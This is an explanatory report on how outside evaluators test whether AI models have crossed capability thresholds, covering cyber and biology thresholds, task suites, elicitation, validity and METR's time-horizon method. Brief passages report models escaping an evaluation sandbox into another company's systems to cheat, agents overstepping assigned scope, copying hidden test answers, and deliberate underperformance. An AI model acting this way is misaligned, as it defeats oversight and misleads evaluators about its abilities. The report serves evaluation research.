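# How external evaluators establish that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold

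## What a capability threshold is and who checks it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that, once an AI system reaches it, should change what a developer, a government or the public does. AI companies set thresholds in their safety policies, along with the precautions they intend to take when a model reaches them. Other thresholds come from benchmarks, which are public tests with a common scoring rule. People often treat a score above some mark as a sign that a system has a skill. In either case, someone has to establish that the system really has the ability. Developers do this for their own models. External evaluators, meaning people and organizations outside the developer, try to do it independently, usually with less access.

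On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that threshold in either of two ways. It can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) Or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal. By September, OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), experts leading the tests saw the model find unknown vulnerabilities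 in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working exploits for them.

This classification is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to check, because an outsider cannot try the model on a real power grid, and the most convincing evidence, a list of working exploits, may be too dangerous to publish. Evaluators rule a threshold in by showing that a system has reached it, and rule it out by showing that the system has not. The August wording, "cannot rule out", falls between the two, and developers are now often in that position. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in February that "confidently ruling out" an earlier threshold for automated AI research was getting harder, and that the assessments involved were more subjective than it would like.

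### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a system can do when someone seriously tries to get its best work out of it. Propensity is what the system tends to do. Risk is the harm that could follow, given who has the system and what obstacles they face.

OpenAI's figures show that Astra is a stronger hacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less prone to overstepping its assigned scope. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it strays outside that scope. Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. OpenAI designed the test in response to an incident it had disclosed in July. Models in an internal hacking evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where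 they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident required both hacking ability and a tendency to overstep, and *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, treats it as an early case of the two multiplying each other.

A propensity figure depends on the situation as well as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model family, reports that GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions in coding work more than GPT-5.5 did, but that "absolute rates remain low". Those low rates can be consistent with 48% on a test designed to tempt the model.

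Risk depends on more than capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy that defines the Critical level, describes each capability separately from the severe harm it could lead to. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards can lower the risk without changing the capability. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Risk also depends on physical obstacles. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which tested models from mid-2025, found no significant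 effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares thresholds based on training compute, risk and capability. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always bring more risk. A threshold on risk itself targets the right quantity, but nobody can estimate future risks reliably. Capability is a compromise, since it is a better guide to risk than compute and easier to measure than risk. It has become the most common basis for developers' hacking thresholds. However, a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold does not establish how much harm to expect.

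### Three kinds of threshold

OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The company rated GPT-5.6 High because Sol and the smaller Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target unaided. The policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI restated the Critical definition in August 2026 when applying it to Astra.

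Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, sets a different kind of threshold, which concerns the speed of AI progress. It covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares that rate with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.

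Doubling here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 18, because the two years' gains multiply.

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't meet the threshold either. An earlier version of the policy allowed that reading, but Anthropic excluded it in April. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and uses a simple model to estimate how far apart the two readings are. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power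 for experiments. If the two count equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. These numbers are rough, but a threshold of doubled productivity would clearly be much easier to cross.

A score on a public benchmark is the simplest kind of threshold to state. OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score", meaning that almost no room for improvement remains on that set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. No safeguard depends on either score, but the scores affect what people feel entitled to claim publicly and how useful the tests are for comparing later models.

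### Who checks, and what they can see

Benchmark maintainers write the questions, hold the answers and control the scoring. They can keep some questions secret and run every model under the same settings. They normally cannot see what a developer trained its model on, so they may be unable to tell whether the answers leaked into the training data. The scores people cite also don't always come from the maintainers. The Astra scores above are OpenAI's, and a maintainer would have to rerun the model to confirm them. Maintainers also have to keep fixing their tests. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, revised its task collection in 2026 by adding tasks that take people longer and removing flawed ones.

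Operators of services where people use models, such as coding products and hosting sites, see large numbers of real requests and often what happened to the answers, which no benchmark contains. But because users choose the tasks, there is seldom a known right answer or a fixed level of difficulty. Each operator also has only its own records. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events, according to CSIS, while OpenAI held the records of the evaluation that had set the models running. Privacy rules can further limit what an operator can analyze. When OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, it analyzed only text-only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. An outside operator with similar privacy rules would have a similar gap.

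Independent researchers have widely varying levels of access. Some can use only the released model with its safeguards on, as a paying customer would. Others receive internal information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, which is almost the only way to study a threshold about a company's pace of progress. In return, Anthropic could redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot trace how it reached them. METR also relies on AI companies for access to models and for tokens, the units in which they measure use.

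Researchers who test the same model can also reach different conclusions from the developer's. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The firm saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", a phrase close to the one in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

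Government institutes can sometimes get access that customers cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had been through a security design review, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies that it contained "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so the models had to find a weakness its builders had not planted. The results are good evidence of the models' raw ability, but they don't measure what a member of the public could do with the same models, because the safeguards were off.

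On that last point, even a government body may have to take the developer's word. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, in an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

### One coding task, from instruction to score

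Most of these evaluators use task suites, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has an instruction, an environment and a scoring rule. In an invented but ordinary coding task, for example, a small program that turns bank statements into spreadsheets drops the last transaction of any month that ends on a Sunday. The instruction is a description of the symptom and a request to repair the fault without changing the existing tests. The environment is an isolated computer that holds the program's files. The scoring rule is a script that runs twenty further tests, which the solver never sees, and scores the work 1 if all twenty pass and 0 otherwise.

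A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt the task, it has to be part of an agent, which is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can work over many steps. The software that connects the model to the tools is called the harness. It sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model replies with a request to list the files. The harness carries out the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the agent has found a comparison that stops one day early, changed it, run the visible tests and reported that the job is finished. The harness also limits time, text and internet access. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can before they measure it.

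This single attempt is called a run. Suppose nineteen of the hidden tests pass and one fails because the agent's repair doesn't work in leap years. The score is 0, although the agent's last message reported success. That message is a self-report, and the evaluator counts the score instead. The log records both, along with every other message, tool call and output, so readers can learn things from it that the score doesn't show. For example, an agent that scored 1 might have found the hidden tests and copied the expected answers, which evaluators call cheating or reward hacking.

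Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may do better or worse on another run, and evaluators repeat the attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is much better evidence of a dependable ability than one success. If the agent in the bank-statement example passes seven runs out of ten, its success rate is 70%. Whether that is impressive depends on how hard the task is for people, so evaluators have programmers attempt it under the same conditions and record how many succeed and how long they take. These results give a human baseline. With baselines for a whole suite of tasks, an evaluator can estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the agent should succeed at a given rate, usually half.

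### The order of the work

To check whether Astra deserves its Critical rating, an evaluator would first turn the threshold's wording into a claim that could be proved false, replacing "many" systems with a number and "hardened" with a description of actual defenses. The evaluator then builds or chooses tasks that fit the claim, since an existing suite may measure something easier. The next step is to run the agent many times under recorded conditions and read the logs before trusting the scores, because a success obtained by cheating should not count. From these results, the evaluator estimates a success rate or a time horizon, with a margin of error that reflects how few tasks and runs there were. The evaluator compares that estimate with what happens when people use the system outside the test, where instructions are vaguer and defenders fight back. Finally, the evaluator decides whether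 the evidence shows that the system crossed the threshold, shows that it did not, or leaves the question open. If the question is open, the remaining decision is whether to apply the precautions anyway, as OpenAI did for Astra in August.

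## Turning the written threshold into a claim that can be tested

The wording of a threshold usually leaves open several questions that somebody has to answer before testing can start. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold covers models that provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". It is unclear how much uplift is sufficient or how much harm is severe. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that this threshold depends on the harm that results, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Companies often settle such questions with private tests, which makes the answers hard for anyone else to verify.

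Anterola and colleagues propose estimating the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage per success. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success come to $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the chance to 3%, the total is $45 million, so AI has added $25 million. Testing the model mainly helps estimate the chance of success. The other figures require data about attackers and victims, which is often missing. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues fill the gaps with assumptions that they call illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set a number.

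External evaluators mostly work on the narrower question of what the model can do. That question also takes several decisions to pin down.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any agent that "can do a day's software work unaided". The evaluator first has to define that ability. A programmer's day may consist of one long job or sixteen half-hour ones, and an agent that handles the short jobs might never manage the long one. The length of a job also depends on who does it, since someone who knows the program may need two hours for a repair that takes a newcomer eight. The evaluator might settle on single, self-contained jobs that take an experienced programmer who is new to the project about eight hours. This leaves out much of a real working day, such as finding out what a client wants or deciding which job is worth doing.

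The evaluator next chooses an indicator, which is something they can observe. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The ability to do a day's software work is closer to a construct, so the evaluator needs a criterion to represent it. One candidate is the share of runs in which the agent's program passes every hidden test. This share doesn't capture anything the tests don't check, such as whether another programmer could understand the code.

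The third decision is what success rate to use as the cut-off, because the word "can" does not specify one. A rate of 50% is reasonable for asking whether jobs of this length are within the agent's reach. A manager who wanted to stop checking the work would need a much higher rate. For a dangerous ability, even a low rate may be concerning, because an attacker can keep trying. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can support an invalid claim if the cut-off doesn't suit the purpose.

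The evaluator then fixes the test conditions. "Unaided" presumably excludes human hints, but the word doesn't settle whether the agent may search the web or enlist copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts who tested Astra on a hardened browser gave it no ideas or direction, but it had web access, the browser's source code and up to 64 subagents (other agents working under it). Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, so it would have failed under a 24-hour limit.

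The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Counting the best of ten makes sense when a user can easily tell which attempt worked, but it exaggerates the agent's usefulness when someone has to check all ten by hand. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, describes a case in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

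With these choices made, the vague phrase becomes a claim that could turn out to be false:

> The agent passes every hidden test in at least half of its runs on 50 software jobs, with five runs per job. Each job takes experienced programmers new to the project six to ten hours. The agent has a command line, web access and $600 of computing per run, and nobody helps it after the first instruction.

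Before the first run, the evaluator should also write down what each result will mean. If the success rate is above 50% by more than the margin of error, the claim holds. If it is below 50% by more than the margin of error, and better prompts and tools have stopped raising it, the claim fails. Any other result leaves the question open. Deciding this in advance is important because people can nearly always find a reason to discount a score that surprises them.

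### From a difficulty curve to a single level

The claim above concerns jobs of roughly one length, but many task suites cover a range of difficulties. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how to reduce the results from such a suite to a single capability level. The evaluator groups the tasks by difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the success rate for each group. The curve normally starts near 100% for easy tasks and falls towards zero for the hardest. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve drops to a success rate the evaluator chose beforehand, such as 10%.

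Two agents with the same level can be quite different. These are invented success rates for jobs of four lengths:

| | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Agent B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 8% |

With a cut-off of 10%, both agents have a level of eight hours. If we draw straight lines between the points, a cut-off of 50% gives Agent A a level of a little over five hours and Agent B a level of two hours. Agent A would be better to work with, but Agent B may be more worrying if the tasks are dangerous, because it sometimes completes a 16-hour job and Agent A never does.

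The level also hides differences between tasks of equal difficulty. An agent that passes every database job and fails every graphics job gets the same 50% as one that passes half of each. Irregular accepts that the method loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one number. It seems reasonable to ask Irregular to publish the curve as well.

### Ruling in and ruling out

A few hard successes can be enough to establish a capability, because even one genuine example shows that the system can do the task. The evaluator must still check that the example meets the threshold's conditions. Astra's first browser exploit worked, but OpenAI's experts later found that the build it targeted lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took it another 12 hours. Without this second success, the test would have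 been much weaker evidence that Astra could exploit hardened targets.

Even then, successes on one browser and one operating system don't obviously amount to the "many" systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI also had benchmark results, and Irregular had found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, though none of the seven hardest. The finding still required some judgment about what "many" means. Thresholds that specify a success rate need even more evidence. Three successes in the 250 runs of the worked example would show that the agent can occasionally finish a day-long job, but not that it does so half the time.

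Ruling a capability out is harder because an agent may fail for other reasons, such as lacking a tool, giving up early or putting a correct answer in the wrong format. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which elicitation affected performance on some agent tasks much more than the model version did. Stein-Perlman describes a case in which Meta concluded from its own hacking tests that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thought the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

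A model may also underperform on purpose. For these reasons, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish a capability result as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions, so that others know what nobody has tried. OpenAI describes its Astra results as a lower bound. Weak elicitation is especially risky when a developer tests in two stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which the developer runs in-depth tests with full elicitation only if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. A preliminary test with weak elicitation could wrongly rule out the capability, and the developer would then skip the in-depth tests.

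The tasks also have to be hard enough for the system to fail some of them. Failure on a fairly easy test can rule out a harder ability that depends on the skills tested. For example, an agent that can't finish two-hour repairs after serious elicitation is unlikely to finish eight-hour ones. Once agents pass all the two-hour repairs, that test can no longer rule out the ability to do longer ones, and the evaluator needs to test longer repairs.

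The two possible errors have different consequences. If an evaluator wrongly rules out a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. This can be irreversible if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then keep a copy. If an evaluator wrongly rules one in, the developer wastes time and users lose access to something useful. OpenAI's precautions with Astra give some idea of these losses. In August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. By September, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks and warned that the new safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

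When the possible harm is catastrophic, it makes sense to accept more false alarms and take precautions once nobody can rule the capability out. A company using the same test to decide whether to hand its programming over to an agent loses more by overestimating the agent than by underestimating it, so it should demand strong evidence that the agent can do the work.

### Whether the test measures the ability

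A precise claim about 50 jobs can be true and still be weak evidence about a day's software work. Researchers call this a problem of validity, a term from psychological testing. Validity depends on both the test and what someone wants to conclude from the score. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

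Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In the worked example, an agent might pass because it remembers published solutions to the same jobs, so the score would partly measure memory. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, raised a similar problem. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI suspected that such knowledge had inflated the score and built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

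Content validity depends on how well the suite covers the work it is meant to represent. If all 50 jobs are website repairs, the suite omits most kinds of software and may omit whole activities, such as designing a new program. The evaluator could improve coverage by listing the kinds of jobs programmers do and drawing some from each. Even a suite with good coverage can be misleading if its tasks or scorers are flawed.

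A score has criterion validity if it agrees with a standard that people already have reason to trust. The evaluator could ask senior programmers to rate the agents' finished work without knowing which agent produced it, and check whether agents with higher scores get better ratings. Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity in which the standard is a later outcome. In the worked example, that outcome might be the share of day-long jobs that each agent completes for real companies over the following six months. A score that predicts this share well is useful for deciding where to use the agent, even if nobody agrees on what underlying ability the score reflects.

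Published benchmarks often provide little evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The search began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Keyword filtering and then screening by a language model reduced these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

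The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% of the articles compared results with human performance. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so some of the reported differences between models could be due to chance.

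These percentages involve considerable judgment. Two reviewers read each article in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides no evidence on how good developers' private threshold tests are. But it does show that publication at a leading conference is weak evidence that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors precisely define the ability being tested, then explain how the tasks and scoring follow from that definition.

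Evaluators can also examine validity by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings, while tests of different abilities should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which concerned capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings on the capability benchmarks often agreed as closely across different abilities as within the same one. The benchmarks may fail to separate the abilities, or the abilities may improve together as models get better. The study covered only tasks with a single exchange, so its results may not hold for long agent tasks. Still, an evaluator who gets the same ranking from 50 software jobs as from a general knowledge quiz should hesitate to claim that the jobs measure something specific to software.

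### Whether developers say what would change their minds

In 2025, Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that they mostly did not explain how the results supported the companies' conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI judged that it had not reached the High threshold, without explaining how it reached that judgment or which scores would have changed it. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without any human comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not say what they meant or which tests determined its conclusions.

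OpenAI's report on Astra, from September 2026, is much clearer about biology. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each of the four tests relevant to the High level. Three thresholds are the scores of experts at about the 80th percentile, and the one for tacit knowledge is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes:

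| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. One of those three results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The report also sets provisional thresholds for four tests of the Critical level in biology, based partly on advice from outside experts, and Astra reached none of them. OpenAI does not say how many tests a model must pass to reach either level, but readers can see whether each result counts for or against it.

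The same report is less informative about AI research. Astra solved 78.05% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but doesn't give the threshold in the text. For hacking, OpenAI explains what Astra achieved, but doesn't specify how many exploits or systems would have been enough.

Anthropic has also become more explicit about individual tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "benchmarks of notable capability", the scores it considers significant. On a test of designing RNA sequences, the model exceeded the benchmark, which was the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. It also exceeded the benchmark for predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, because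 expert testers found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgment poor. This is defensible, since Anthropic describes the two tests as necessary but insufficient. But the conclusion then rests on the experts' opinions, and Anthropic doesn't specify what they would have had to report to change it. Anthropic had already called the same conclusion about an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before.

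Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests for automated AI research, because recent models have exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. It relies instead on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast its research is progressing. Such evidence can be useful, but it needs the same care as a task suite. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a February case in which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out this capability in Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

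Five of the sixteen respondents, all employees, initially chose an answer above the lowest. After Anthropic followed up with them, fifteen respondents had given the lowest answer and one had never directly answered the question. Even if all sixteen had given the lowest answer, the result would have been compatible with a 49% chance that the model could do the job. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating the job. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" and asking more people.

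## Building the tasks and the human baseline

To test a claim about day-long software jobs, an evaluator needs jobs that take people about a day and a scoring method that gives the same result whoever applies it. METR's task suite is a useful example because METR has published what it changed and why. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses a version with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

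### Writing and checking a task

METR counts work as a single task only if people can't easily divide it. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the solver has to remember what they have already tried.

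A task begins as an idea, which someone then turns into a full specification. METR's public call for tasks, *Bounty*, treated the idea and the specification as separate pieces of work. It offered a 10% chance of $200, worth only $20 on average, for an idea that METR went on to specify.

In the bank-statement task described earlier, the hidden tests must follow from the description of the fault. A leap-year test is fair, because the instruction covers every month that ends on a Sunday, and February 29 can fall on one. A test that required the program to sort transactions by size would be unfair, because nobody asked for that. Someone other than the task's writer should then attempt it, because the writer already knows the answer and may not notice what the instruction leaves out.

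Even specialists miss a lot of faults in tasks. METR's first suite had 170 tasks. METR later added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and updated 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST, an existing collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the first version of the suite. Of the 53 updates, 27 changed a task's definition, 13 changed the estimate of how long it takes people, and 13 changed both. METR generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat. If all the updates were to original tasks, METR removed or redefined 55 of the original 170, nearly a third.

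The new suite gave different results for the same models. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A policy that required safeguards at a time horizon of three hours would have applied to GPT-5 on the new suite but not on the old one, so anyone who writes a threshold in hours should name the version of the suite.

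### Timing people

METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

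METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For three people, this means multiplying their times and taking the cube root. If they take 3, 4 and 18 hours, the geometric mean is ∛(3 × 4 × 18) = 6 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 8 hours and 20 minutes. One very slow person therefore has less influence on the result. METR also predicts an agent's success from the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen. The geometric mean fits this method because it is the average on that scale.

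Because METR uses only successful attempts, it can underestimate how long hard tasks take. If two of six people finish a task in five hours and the other four give up after ten, the recorded time is five hours, although most of the group would have needed more than ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. Stronger contractors may also have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical contractor. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this and has asked METR for it.

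The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work biases the times in the other direction. An employee who knows a program may remember where the relevant code is, why a colleague wrote it that way and which repairs have failed. A contractor has to work this out or do without it. METR therefore thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

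This makes a time horizon easy to misread, since an agent with an eight-hour horizon would probably fail at a job that takes an experienced employee eight hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Lack of context may only partly explain these failures, but they are compatible with long time horizons on METR's suite.

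### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, because that time is a good predictor of whether models succeed. An agent may still take much less time than a person, or fail at something a person finds quick. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation for why human time is predictive, which is that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

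However, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. In one estimate, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using a curve that could bend to fit the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although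 both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots of how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

Such plots depend on accurate human times, but most of the times for long tasks are estimates. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. It had measured them for 6 of the original 14. One obstacle is the amount of skilled labor required. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours, and some people will spend days on the task and fail.

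If an agent completes one of the other 26 tasks, it is less clear how many hours of human work that success represents. If experts estimate 12 hours for a group of tasks that would take people 6, an agent that succeeds at half of them will appear to have a 12-hour horizon instead of a 6-hour one. More runs will not correct this, nor will more tasks if experts overestimate those too. Adding more long tasks did narrow METR's margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculated these margins as if it knew the human times exactly, and allowing for uncertainty in those times widens them.

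To support the claim about six-to-ten-hour jobs in the worked example, the evaluator should pay to have people timed on at least a good sample of the tasks. If that is too expensive, it would be safer to describe the tasks the agent can do and present the hours as a rough guide.

### Whether a pass means success

Accurate human times are of little use if the scores are wrong. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, separates two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator wants to test. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the job. The bank-statement task lacks task validity if the agent can find and copy the expected answers. It lacks outcome validity if the hidden tests never include a month that ends on a Sunday, because the broken program would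 then pass.

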